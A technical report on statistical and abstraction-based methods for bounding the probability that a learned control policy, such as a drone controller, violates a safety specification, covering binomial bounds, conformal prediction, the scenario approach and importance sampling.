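# Bounding the probability that a learned control policy violates a safety specification: sampling methods and finite abstractions

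## What has to be stated before a violation probability can be bounded

A control policy is a rule that maps the observed state of a machine to a control input, such as how far to turn a rudder or how hard to brake. Engineers increasingly learn these rules from data, usually as neural networks with far too many parameters for anyone to judge their safety by reading them. Two families of methods can still bound the probability that a machine under such a policy violates a stated safety requirement. One computes the bound from random samples, and the other replaces the continuous system with a finite model that a computer can check exhaustively. Either bound means little unless its user knows what is random, what counts as a failure and how long the machine runs.

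### The closed loop and its specification

The object of study is the closed loop, meaning the machine and its policy running together. In discrete time it follows

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t)),

where x(t) is the state at step t, π is the trained policy, w(t) is random noise and f is the physics.

Take a drone in a corridor 100 m long with a wall at the far end. Its state has two entries, position p and velocity v, and one step lasts 0.1 s. The policy outputs an acceleration u of at most 0.5 m/s² in either direction. Gusts add a random acceleration w of at most 0.2 m/s², and a limiter holds the speed at or below 1 m/s. Apart from the limiter, the equations are

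p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.1 v(t) and v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.1 (u(t) + w(t)).

Because the gusts are random, a single start can lead to many different flights.

Checking the network by itself misses this feedback. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates tools that examine one decision from tools that examine a whole trajectory. The single-decision tools are more mature and can establish, for example, that no sensor reading close to a given one makes the network command forward flight into an obstacle. But a policy can pass such a test at every step and still crash, because each small error changes the states it reaches next.

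A safety specification is a yes-or-no requirement on the trajectory. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, define the two common kinds for a start x₀ and a horizon of T steps. With S as the set of safe states and G as a set of goal states inside S, they are

- safety: x(t) is in S for every t from 0 to T;
- reach-avoid: x(t) is in G for some t up to T, and the state has stayed in S until then.

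For the drone, safety over 1,200 steps means not touching the wall for two minutes. A reach-avoid specification might require it to reach a landing strip between 90 and 95 m within that time without touching the wall first. A drone that hovers at its starting point for the full two minutes satisfies the safety specification but not the reach-avoid one.

The time horizon has to be stated because a bound on the risk at each step gives a weaker guarantee over a longer run. Suppose that at every state the drone can visit, the next step leads to a crash with probability at most 0.0001. Over 1,200 steps, the drone then stays safe with probability at least 0.9999^1200, or about 89%. Over an hour, which is 36,000 steps, that lower bound falls to 2.7%. Bounds for short windows weaken in a similar way. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026),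 a paper on driving under changing conditions, extends a guarantee for the next n steps to a longer horizon by adding the failure bounds for each window, so the total grows linearly with time. If each ten-second window has a failure bound of 1%, the total reaches 100% after 1,000 seconds and is no longer informative.

An unbounded horizon therefore needs a different argument. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove that, when the safe set and the noise are bounded, some initial state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, which is a region that no permitted noise sequence can push the state out of. Their method first finds such a region, then bounds the probability of reaching it safely within K steps. If each step goes as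 required with probability at least 1−ε, this probability is at least (1−ε)^K. The same lower bound applies to staying safe forever, because the state cannot leave the region once it arrives.

The drone can have such a region around a hover point because its motors can overpower the gusts. If the engineer instead models the gusts as Gaussian, their strength has no upper limit. A long enough run of strong gusts will then eventually push the drone into the wall under any policy, so the probability of never hitting the wall is zero. Chen and colleagues remark that infinite-horizon safety is hard to achieve for most practical systems, which is one reason much of the literature works with a finite T.

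### Three quantities under one name

Papers in this field use "violation probability", or a close synonym, for three different things.

One violation probability is the probability that a run from a given start fails because of noise. Suppose the drone's network brakes slightly late, and gusts carry one in a thousand flights that start at rest at p = 0 into the wall. The violation probability from that start is 0.001. From p = 99.5 m at full speed it is 1, because stopping takes about 0.7 m even with full braking and the most helpful gusts. Chen and colleagues ask for a bound that holds at every permitted start, while Wu and colleagues ask for one that holds at every start in the set they certify.

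The violation probability can also mean the probability that a newly drawn case leads to failure, where the start or the environment is drawn at random as well as the noise. Suppose 98% of launches begin at rest at p = 0 and crash with probability 0.001, while the other 2% begin at full speed half a metre from the wall and always crash. A new flight then crashes with probability 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1, or about 2.1%. This is an average over the fleet, and neither kind of launch has that crash probability.

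Without noise, the gap between the average violation probability over all starts and the probability from a particular start is widest, because each start either always fails or never does. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, study a noise-free system of three simulated vehicles that must avoid each other, with nine state variables in total. A neural network supplies both the steering policy and a set of supposedly safe starts. The method bounds the fraction of that set which is unsafe, but however small that fraction is, a start inside it is certain to fail. Relaxing the bound from 0.001% to 0.026% enlarged the certified set by about 45%.

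When the environment varies, a single claim can involve two kinds of randomness. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) describes a drone that must carry a payload across a valley. Gusts make the drone's movements random within a mission, and the specification may require it to reach the target with probability above 0.99. The weather also changes from day to day, and the designer wants the specification to be achievable on at least 90% of days. The 90% figure doesn't measure how the drone performs on the remaining days, when the mission might succeed 98% of the time or never. The bound also allows a new flight strategy to be chosen each day once the weather is known, so it does not certify a single fixed network.

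The remaining quantity concerns a certificate, a function of the state whose inequalities, if they hold at all required states, imply a bound on the probability of failure. When an engineer checks those inequalities only at sampled states, the violation probability is the share of the state space, under the sampling distribution, on which some inequality fails, not the probability that the system itself fails. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) report a reach-avoid probability of 0.999994 and a share of possible violations of at most 0.00013 for a ten-dimensional system. As they make clear, the reach-avoid probability follows only if the inequalities also hold inside the small uncertified region, where their sampling method gives no guarantee.

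A certificate may support no conclusion about many flights even if its inequality fails only in a small region. Suppose that in the corridor the inequality fails wherever p is between 50.0 and 50.1 m. This band is 0.1% of the state space under uniform sampling, a figure unrelated to the 0.1% crash probability from p = 0. The drone moves at most 0.1 m per step, so every flight from the near half of the corridor to the landing strip passes through the band, and the certificate supports no conclusion about any of those flights. Conversely, an inequality can fail on a third of the state space without consequence if no flight ever goes there.

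### What ε and β measure

A bound computed from random data can be false because the data were unlucky. Sampling methods therefore make a claim on two levels: with confidence 1−β, the violation probability is at most ε. Writing V for the true violation probability of whatever the procedure has produced or tested, the claim is

Pr_data(V ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − β.

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes "two nested probability layers". The inner probability, which ε bounds, is taken over new cases. β applies to the outer probability, which is taken over the draw of the data, and Lin and Bansal explain it as the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample.

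Suppose a thousand teams each collect their own data and apply the same procedure with β = 0.01. On average, at most ten of them publish a false bound. Once a team has its data, V is a fixed number that is either below ε or not, so β is not the probability that this team's policy is unsafe or that its drone crashes. A policy with ε = 0.2 and β = 10⁻⁹ may crash on one flight in five, and the small β only gives high confidence that the crash rate is no higher. If the team fixed ε before seeing the data, the probability that the next case fails, taken over both the data and that case, is at most ε + β.

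Lowering ε takes many more samples than raising the confidence. In the standard bounds that Samari and colleagues review, the required number of samples grows with the logarithm of 1/β but in proportion to 1/ε, which is why Lin and Bansal can set β to 10⁻¹⁶. With few samples, higher confidence still means a noticeably larger ε. Badings and colleagues give an example in which all ten sampled environments meet the specification. In the notation used here, ε is 0.206 at 90% confidence and 0.369 at 99%. With a hundred such samples, these values are 0.023 and 0.045.

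Notation varies between papers. Wu and colleagues write δ where this report writes β, Badings and colleagues use β for the confidence itself, and Kong and colleagues use β for a level of the certificate function.

It also matters whether the confidence covers one state or all of them at once. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) distinguishes between these cases. A guarantee for one fixed state holds with confidence 1−β at that state, but a guarantee computed from the same data may be wrong at another state, and the drone moves to a different state after one random step. For guarantees over several steps, the paper uses a version in which the confidence covers all the certified states together for a single draw of the data.

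A worst-case guarantee covers every noise sequence that the model permits, so it has neither ε nor β. It is stronger than a probabilistic guarantee, but often too strict to obtain. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, object that worst-case reachability analysis marks a system as unsafe even when the probability of reaching an unsafe state is extremely low. The late-braking drone is marked unsafe whether the fatal run of gusts comes once in a thousand flights or once in 10²⁰.

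By contrast, a simulated success rate can overstate a policy's safety. If a team flies the drone from p = 0 a thousand times in simulation and sees no crash, the success rate is 100%. But a policy that crashes with probability 0.001 on each flight would produce the same record with probability 0.999^1000, about 37%. The record supports a bound only after a calculation, in the simplest case the binomial bound, converts the number of crashes in those flights into an ε and a β.

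### Random samples or a finite model

Sampling methods need independent draws from the distribution that the claim is about, and a simulator or recorded data from separate runs to show what happens in each draw. They do not need the equations of motion, although some methods use them. Wu and colleagues, for instance, assume that the dynamics are known and sample only the noise. The meaning of ε depends on what the user samples. Sampling gust sequences from one fixed start gives a bound for that start, sampling random launches gives a bound for the next launch, and sampling random states at which to test a certificate gives a bound on the uncertified share of the state space. Samari and colleagues point out that independent samples require restarting the system repeatedly, which suits simulators much better than physical machines.

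Abstraction methods divide the state space into cells and build a finite model whose states stand for the cells. They then compute the probability of reaching an unsafe cell, assuming the worst case wherever the behavior inside a cell is uncertain. They need the system's equations and noise distribution, or at least sound bounds on both. The method of Katz and colleagues takes a trained network, a stochastic model of the dynamics and a specification, and returns an upper bound on the failure probability for each starting cell. If the engineer knows a transition probability only to within a range, the model can use an interval instead. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys this and other kinds of uncertainty. If the equations and the noise distribution are exact, the result holds for every start in the cell and involves no β. If the noise distribution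 has been estimated from data, the result depends on β again. The drawback is that the number of cells in a uniform grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### A complete claim

For the drone, a complete claim from random samples could read: "When the drone flies with these frozen network weights, starts from a state drawn from last year's launch distribution, and meets gusts drawn from the fitted wind model, the probability that it touches the wall within 1,200 steps is at most 0.03, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶." This claim specifies the policy, the distribution of starting states, the wind model, the violation and its time limit, the probability bound, and the confidence level.

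- The policy. Retraining the network, or letting it adapt in flight, produces a different closed loop, and the bound does not carry over.
- The specification, including the exact unsafe set. A bound on touching the wall is no bound on failing to land.
- The horizon, in steps or as explicitly unbounded.
- The distribution of everything random: noise, starts, environments, or the states at which someone checked a certificate. A bound for every start in a set should name the set.
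- ε, together with the event whose probability it bounds. For a certificate checked at samples, that event is a failed inequality at a random state.
- β, with the data whose draw it refers to. Where the bound rests on exact equations and an exact noise law, β is zero, and the claim then depends on those equations being right.

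## Testing a finished policy on independent runs

If none of 454 simulated flights crashes, an engineer can support the claim that the drone's crash probability is at most 0.03 with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. The engineer freezes the network, draws a fresh start and gust sequence for each flight from the stated distributions, and counts the flights in which the drone touches the wall within 1,200 steps.

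### The binomial bound

Let N be the number of runs, fixed in advance, and k the number that violate the specification. The bound ε is the solution of

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(N,i) ε^i (1−ε)^{N−i} = β,

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability that a policy with violation probability ε fails at most k times in N runs. It falls as ε grows, so any policy worse than the solution would produce a record this good with probability below β.

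Whatever the true violation probability V is, the bound is false with probability below β, which gives the confidence level. The bound is false only when k is so low that a policy with that V would fail k times or fewer with probability below β, and all the counts that low together have a probability below β. Statisticians call the solution the upper Clopper–Pearson limit. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, call the calculation binomial tail inversion and describe it as the tightest way to turn a test record into a bound.

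With no failures, only the first term of the sum remains:

(1−ε)^N = β, so ε = 1 − β^{1/N} ≈ ln(1/β)/N.

For β = 10⁻⁶ the logarithm is 13.8, so 10,000 clean runs give ε ≈ 0.0014. The late-braking drone, which crashes on one flight in a thousand, would complete 10,000 flights without crashing with probability 0.000045. This is 45 times β, so 10,000 clean runs are not enough to rule out such a drone at this confidence.

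Many papers use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which gives ε = k/N + √(ln(1/β)/(2N)). For 10,000 runs and β = 10⁻⁶, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Failures k | Observed rate | Binomial ε | Hoeffding ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0014 | 0.0263 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0034 | 0.0273 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0156 | 0.0363 |

Hoeffding's margin has the same width at every failure rate, although the number of failures varies much less from test to test when the policy rarely fails. To reach a bound of 0.0014 when no run fails, Hoeffding's inequality requires 3.6 million runs. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside Hoeffding's. Clopper–Pearson requires far fewer runs even in its worst case, a failure rate near one half. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) report in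 *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 9,701 runs with Clopper–Pearson and 18,445 with Hoeffding.

They also list methods that don't achieve their stated confidence level, including the textbook interval based on the normal distribution. If no run violates the specification, that interval is useless because its estimated variance is zero, which makes its upper limit zero too.

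An engineer who recomputes the Clopper–Pearson interval after every flight and stops once it is narrow enough makes a subtler error. Lucky streaks then end the test too soon, and Budde and colleagues calculate that coverage sometimes falls below the stated 90%. Of the ten tools they surveyed that let users choose the precision instead of the number of runs, only two used a provably sound method by default. To keep the stated coverage, the engineer can fix N beforehand, or allocate part of β to a rough first estimate and use it to set N for a second stage.

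The test is impractical for very small violation probabilities. Establishing a bound of 10⁻⁹ at β = 10⁻⁶ takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ runs without a violation. At two minutes per flight, that is about 52,000 years of flying, or about 50 years on a simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time. If the plan allows for one crash, the required number of runs rises by about a fifth, from 13.8/ε to 16.7/ε.

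### Why the size of the system does not matter

The formula does not depend on the state dimension or the number of network weights. Each run counts only as a pass or a failure, and the number of failures in independent runs with the same failure probability is always binomial. A controller with four coefficients and a network with a hundred million weights therefore get the same ε from the same record. Each run of a larger system may take longer to simulate, but the engineer needs the same number of runs.

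This holds only because the policy was final before the test began. An engineer who retrains the network on the flights that crashed, and then counts crashes on those same flights, needs a different kind of bound. When data are scarce, setting runs aside for the test also leaves fewer for training. Paccagnan and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a network that classifies handwritten digits. Using more of the data for the test makes the trained network perform worse, while using less makes the bound looser. With a simulator, engineers can generate extra runs for the test using only more computing time.

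### Scores instead of passes and failures

In a pass/fail test, a flight that clears the wall by 2 cm counts the same as one that never comes near it. Split conformal prediction uses the difference between them. The engineer scores each run in a held-out calibration set by how badly it went, then takes one of the highest scores as a limit that a new run's score will probably not exceed.

Suppose the engineer records how close each of 999 flights came to the wall, and the tenth-smallest distance is 0.4 m. The recorded distances divide the range of possible distances into 1,000 intervals, and a new flight's closest distance is equally likely to fall into any of them. Ten of those intervals lie below 0.4 m, so the new flight comes closer than the tenth-smallest distance with probability 10/1,000, or 1%.

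That 1% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new flights. For a particular set of 999 flights, the probability may be higher. It follows a Beta distribution across calibration sets, and putting k = 9 into the binomial equation bounds it at 3.2% with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, distinguish these two guarantees. The distinction matters because a paper that reports only "99% coverage" usually means the average.

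Lin and Bansal prove that split conformal prediction is a special case of the scenario approach, which is why the same equation appears in both places. Finding the smallest number g such that every calibration score is at most g, after discarding the k largest scores, is a scenario program (an optimisation that enforces only sampled constraints) with a single decision variable. Its solution is the largest remaining score, which is the limit that conformal prediction uses. A known theorem on scenario programs with discarded samples bounds the probability that a new score exceeds g, and for one variable its formula is the binomial sum above.

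O'Sullivan and colleagues also use conformal prediction to derive a known bound on the average violation of a scenario program. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends this link to controller design with discarded samples, but presents the result as an interpretation, not a stronger bound.

When engineers count crashes, they set the limit in advance (touching the wall), and the number of failures depends on the sampled runs. With conformal prediction, they instead choose how many scores will lie above the limit, and the sampled runs determine where that limit falls. Paccagnan and colleagues stress that the engineer must choose the number of scores above the limit before looking at the scores.

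### A learned safe set for three vehicles

Lin and Bansal applied the test to the learned safe set of their three-vehicle system. The cars drive at a constant speed of 0.6 and can only steer, and two cars collide when they come within 0.25 of each other. The system has nine state variables, too many for the usual grid-based solution, which becomes impractical beyond about five.

A neural network trained with a method called DeepReach replaces the grid. For each start, it estimates how much room the closest pair of cars will have to spare if the cars steer as well as they can. A positive value predicts safety, and the slope of the same function determines which way each car steers. Because the network makes errors, Lin and Bansal keep only starts whose predicted value exceeds some level δ. They draw random starts from this set, simulate each one under the network's steering, count the collisions,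 and solve the binomial equation with β = 10⁻¹⁶ to bound the share of unsafe starts in the set.

The earlier version of their method accepted only sets in which no sampled start led to a collision. With 3,684,118 samples, the number required for ε = 10⁻⁵ when there are no failures, it certified a set of volume 0.56 as 99.999% safe. A few badly mispredicted starts had forced δ up, which excluded much of the state space. Allowing collisions and accepting a larger ε increased the volume by about 45%, to 0.81, at 99.974% safety. In one of their examples, 731 of the 3,684,118 starts led to a collision, a rate of 0.020%. At β = 10⁻¹⁶, the binomial equation then gives an ε of about 0.027%.

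Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on where the unsafe starts lie. About one start in 3,800 in the larger set may be unsafe. If the sampling is uniform and nearly all of the unsafe starts are in the layer that the relaxation added, up to one start in 1,200 in that layer is unsafe. A car that often operates near the edge of the certified set would then face a higher risk than the set's average.

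Retraining the network can enlarge the certified set without weakening the safety requirement. Lin and Bansal retrained it on simulated outcomes, penalizing overly optimistic predictions most heavily, and required ε ≤ 10⁻⁴. The volume of the three-car set grew only from 0.782 to 0.80. For a six-dimensional rocket that must land without entering no-go zones, the retrained network yielded a set with a volume of 0.19, where the original had yielded no certifiable set.

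### Choosing the set on the same samples

Lin and Bansal state their theorem for one set, but suggest using it to find a set with a small enough ε. That means trying several levels δ, and each extra level adds another chance that an unrepresentative sample will make a bad set look good. The same concern applies to *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025), which uses their test to compute the level.

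Testing several levels requires a correction, but the correction is small at β = 10⁻¹⁶. If the engineer lists 1,000 levels in advance and tests each at β = 10⁻¹⁶, the probability that any of the thousand bounds is false is at most 10⁻¹³. Keeping that limit at 10⁻¹⁶ instead raises the zero-failure ε by about 19%. At β = 0.001, the thousand error probabilities add up to 1, so there is no guarantee that all the bounds hold together.

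An engineer who does not want to commit to a list can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Budde and colleagues recommend for estimating average rewards. It covers every threshold at once, with a margin of √(ln(2/β)/(2N)). For Lin and Bansal's sample size and β, that margin is 0.0023, almost nine times their ε, so the list is the better choice here.

A fresh batch of runs avoids the problem. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, do this while a simulated racing drone is flying. The drone has to overtake an opponent before a gate, and the two together have 12 state variables. The algorithm draws 158 starts from a ball of states at the edge of a region already certified and simulates the learned policy from each. If any start fails, it shrinks the ball and draws a new batch, repeating until no start in a batch fails. They apply their guarantee only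 to the last batch and leave a guarantee for the full loop to future work.

Adding up the error probabilities solves the simplest version of that problem. If the loop runs at most M batches, the chance that it returns a ball with a violation probability above ε is at most Mβ. Their sample size of 158 is larger than this test requires. For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the zero-failure rule needs only 66 clean runs, and 158 clean runs would support ε = 0.043. But Smith and colleagues point out that the bound holds for starts drawn at random from the ball, and the states the drone meets in a race follow a different distribution.

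### Later work on learned safe sets

Since Lin and Bansal's 2023 study, several groups have worked on the network rather than the test. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) trains the network so that its errors tend to be on the cautious side. The paper simulates the same three-car system, with cars that drive straight ahead until the learned function predicts danger and takes over the steering. From random starting states that had not been verified as safe, 15.5% of runs ended in a collision without the override, 12.6% with a conventionally trained network and 4.2% with the *ConDR* network. On a quadrotor with 13 state variables, the corresponding figures were 8.5%, 8.1% and 5.2%.

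For systems too large to check against an exact solution, they also apply the conformal bound to the error in the equation that the learned function should satisfy. From 200,000 sampled points, they obtain an error limit that holds on 99% of the sampling distribution with confidence 0.999. They do not call this a formal certificate, because the theorem that links the error to safety requires the limit to hold everywhere.

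Their simulations also show that a typical number of collision-free runs gives only a weak bound. On a smaller two-aircraft problem, they tested each network from 400 starting states known to be safe, and no network had a collision against one type of pursuer. At β = 0.01, that result gives an ε of 1.1% for each network.

Other work replaces sampling with worst-case analysis. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) formally bounds the error of the learned function and uses that bound to derive sound inner and outer limits on the reachable set. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) extends this type of analysis to a fixed controller that acts on a perceived state, which may differ from the true one.

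### Looking for rare failures

Few test runs of a good policy end in failure. Importance sampling makes failures more frequent and weights them to correct for this. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) first explore the starting states to find a region where failures seem likely. They then draw a share α of the test runs from that region and the rest from the original distribution. They weight each failure by its probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the mixture. This weight is at most 1/(1−α). The weighted failure count per run still equals the true violation probability in expectation.

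Weighted failures no longer follow a binomial distribution, so the bound takes another form. With Z̄ as the mean of the weighted failures and V̂ as their variance, it is

ε = Z̄ + √(2V̂ ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N−1)(1−α)).

If the exploration misses part of the failure region, the bound becomes looser but stays valid. On a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, a million runs at β = 10⁻⁶ gave a bound of ε = 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from the plain binomial bound. The true violation probability, estimated from 10⁸ runs, was about 0.0137.

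Importance sampling loses this advantage when failures are extremely rare. The last term of the formula remains even when no run fails. At β = 10⁻⁶ it is at least 34/N, compared with a bound of 13.8/N for the plain test with no failures. Certifying a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ would therefore take at least 3.4 × 10¹⁰ runs, more than twice as many as without importance sampling. The method helps when failures are common enough to appear in the runs and most of the uncertainty comes from counting them. Both systems that Dietrich and colleagues tested fail about 1% of the time.

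### Policies with memory

A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has observed so far. Testing on independent runs works unchanged for a policy that uses such a network, because the hidden state evolves with the rest of the system during each run.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead fix a situation, such as a robot standing next to an obstacle, and estimate what share of the hidden states that could have led there make the network choose a bad action. Most combinations of hidden-state values never arise in practice, so they train a classifier on hidden states recorded during training and discard the samples it judges impossible. The error bound is the classifier's measured error rate plus two Hoeffding margins, one for measuring that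 rate and one for counting bad actions. With a 1% classifier error and two margins of 2 percentage points, the estimate is within 5 points of the truth at 99.9% confidence. Each margin requires about 10,400 samples.

On an 8 × 8 navigation grid, the method estimated in 0.02 seconds that 13.4% of hidden states were bad. Computing the share without sampling gave 13.0% but took 1,050 seconds, and sampling without the classifier gave 21%. On a 16 × 16 grid, the computation without sampling ran out of time. The method's estimate there was 0.79% with an error margin of 2.61 points, which guarantees only that the share is below 3.4%. The method handles only discrete states and observations, and it relies on the classifier being as accurate on the sampled hidden states as on its validation data. It also counts every hidden state equally, however often each occurs, so a 13% share does not mean that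 the robot collides on 13% of its runs.

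## The scenario approach: designing and certifying a controller with the same samples

Suppose an engineer wants an interval that contains the drone's stopping position on nearly every flight. If the engineer fixes both ends in advance, 454 flights without a failure support a bound of 3% at β = 10⁻⁶, as in the crash test. If the engineer instead places the ends at the smallest and largest positions recorded on those flights, all 454 positions lie inside automatically. The probability that more than 3% of new flights stop outside is then 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, fifteen times the stated β. With ten adjustable numbers instead of two, the same mistake can raise this probability to 12.5%.

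The binomial bound fails here because the same runs were used to choose the interval and to test it. The scenario approach accounts for this reuse. It optimises a design over N samples, then bounds the design's violation probability from the same samples, using an upper limit on how many of them can have determined the design.

### Convex scenario programs

An engineer can enforce an uncertain constraint in every possible case, or only with a stated probability. Both usually lead to optimisation problems that are too hard to solve. Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *Uncertain convex programs*, proposed enforcing the constraint only in N randomly drawn cases.

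Write θ for the design, a list of d numbers to choose, and Θᵢ for the set of designs that meet the requirement in scenario i. The scenario program is

minimise c·θ subject to θ ∈ Θ₁, θ ∈ Θ₂, …, θ ∈ Θ_N,

where c·θ is a linear cost. The program is convex if every Θᵢ contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The violation probability V(θ) is the probability that a new scenario rules θ out.

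In a convex example, the drone starts at rest at p = 90 m, without its speed limiter. A planner chooses ten accelerations, one for each of the next ten seconds, to move the drone as far forward as possible without touching the wall. These accelerations are the decision variables, so d = 10. One scenario is a sequence of 100 gusts. Each scenario adds only linear inequalities because the drone's position depends linearly on the accelerations.

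A support constraint is a sampled constraint whose removal changes the solution. In the drone's program, the gust sequence that pushes the drone furthest forward over the ten seconds is likely to be one, because the plan could go further without it.

A feasible convex program has at most d support constraints. This follows from Helly's theorem, which says that if finitely many convex sets in d dimensions have no common point, then some d + 1 of them have no common point. The sets Θᵢ and the set of all designs with a lower objective value than the optimum have no common point, since such a point would be a better solution. By the theorem, some d + 1 of these sets have no common point. The set of better designs must be one of them, because the Θᵢ do share a point. The other d constraints therefore rule out every better design by themselves, so removing any constraint outside that group leaves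 the solution unchanged.

### The 2008 theorem

In 2008 Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that the solution θ* satisfies

P^N{V(θ*) > ε} ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N,i) ε^i (1−ε)^{N−i},

where P^N is the probability over the draw of the N samples. Setting the right side equal to β gives the bound. This is the binomial equation with k = d − 1. A design with d free numbers that satisfies every sample therefore gets the same ε as a finished policy that failed d − 1 of its N test runs.

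The theorem assumes that the samples are independent draws from one distribution and that the program is convex. It also assumes that, for every possible set of samples, the feasible region has a non-empty interior and the program has a single best solution, though a tie-breaking rule can select one if there are several. The distribution can be anything, and the engineer does not need to know it.

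Campi and Garatti illustrate the theorem with 1,650 random points in the plane and the strip of smallest vertical width that contains them all. The strip has three free parameters (slope, height and half-width). For ε = 0.01, the three terms of the sum are 6.3 × 10⁻⁸, 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ and 8.7 × 10⁻⁶, which add up to about 10⁻⁵, the probability that the strip misses more than 1% of the distribution. The theorem's bound is exact here because three points always determine the strip. The smallest circle around the same points also has three free parameters, but sometimes two points at opposite ends of a diameter determine it, so 10⁻⁵ is only an upper bound for the circle.

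The original bound of Calafiore and Campi was much looser. It starts from the average of V(θ*), which is at most d/(N+1) for the following reason. If one extra sample violates the solution for the other N, it must be a support constraint of the program with all N + 1 samples. At most d of those samples are support constraints, and the extra one is no more likely to be among them than any other. Markov's inequality then converts the average into a confidence level and gives N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1. Because N grows in proportion to 1/β, high confidence requires very many samples. They later replaced this with the bound C(N,d)(1−ε)^{N−d}, which avoids that problem but is still loose. For the strip it gives 48.4, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

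The table shows how many samples each bound requires for d = 10 and β = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | 2008 theorem | C(N,d)(1−ε)^{N−d} | d/(εβ) − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 581 | 1,344 | 2 × 10⁷ |
| 0.01 | 2,942 | 8,675 | 10⁸ |
| 0.001 | 29,513 | 112,686 | 10⁹ |

The drone's planner therefore needs 2,942 gust sequences to claim that the plan hits the wall with probability at most 1%.

The formula can fail without the feasibility assumption. Campi and Garatti suggested, without a proof, that it would still hold if some draws had no solution. *Random Convex Programs* (Calafiore, 2010) gives a counterexample with one variable and two equally likely constraints, θ ≥ 1 and −2 ≤ θ ≤ −1. Half the time, two samples contain both constraints, and there is no solution. Otherwise the samples are identical, and the solution violates the constraint that was not drawn, so V = 0.5. The probability of getting a solution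 with V above 0.49 is therefore 0.5, but the formula gives an upper limit of 0.51², or about 0.26. An infeasible program can have d + 1 support constraints, and Calafiore proves that the bound holds if the sum runs to d instead of d − 1. For ten variables at ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, this raises N only from 2,942 to about 3,100.

### How the proof works

The proof begins with fully supported problems, in which exactly d support constraints determine the solution. If m ≥ d samples are drawn independently from one distribution, every group of d samples is equally likely to be the support group, so the first d samples are the support group with probability 1/C(m,d).

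This happens exactly when the solution computed from the first d samples also satisfies the other m − d. If that solution has violation probability α, the others all satisfy it with probability (1−α)^{m−d}. Let F(α) be the probability that a solution computed from only d samples has a violation probability of at most α. Averaging over α gives

∫₀¹ (1−α)^{m−d} dF(α) = 1/C(m,d) for every m ≥ d.

The only distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 that satisfies all these equations is F(α) = α^d. When d = 1, the violation probability after one sample is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. When d = 10, a solution computed from ten samples has a violation probability above one half in 99.9% of draws.

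With N samples, V(θ*) exceeds ε if the solution for the support group has a violation probability above ε and the other N − d samples all satisfy it. Adding this up over the C(N,d) possible groups gives

P^N{V(θ*) > ε} = C(N,d) ∫_ε^1 (1−α)^{N−d} · d·α^{d−1} dα,

and repeated integration by parts turns the right side into the binomial sum. The shape of the constraints and the distribution of the samples never enter the calculation.

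For problems with fewer than d support constraints, Campi and Garatti enlarge the solution into a ball until it touches d constraints. Any new constraint that excludes the solution also cuts into the ball, so the exact formula for the ball gives an upper bound for the solution. If several constraints meet the ball in an exceptional way, Campi and Garatti shift every constraint by a small random amount, apply the result, and let the shifts shrink to zero.

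### Discarding samples

A single extreme sample can greatly increase a design's objective value. Calafiore and Campi give an example that minimizes θ, where θ must be at least one million in one case out of a million and at least zero in all others. The minimum is one million if θ must satisfy every case, but zero if a violation probability slightly above 10⁻⁶ is allowed.

An engineer can therefore choose a number r in advance, remove r of the samples and optimise over the rest. The older bound for this procedure, which Calafiore also derives, is

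C(r+d−1, r) Σ_{i=0}^{r+d−1} C(N,i) ε^i (1−ε)^{N−i}.

In the sum, each discarded sample counts as one more failure. The factor in front reflects the choice of which samples to discard, and it can be very large, about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ for d = 10 and r = 50.

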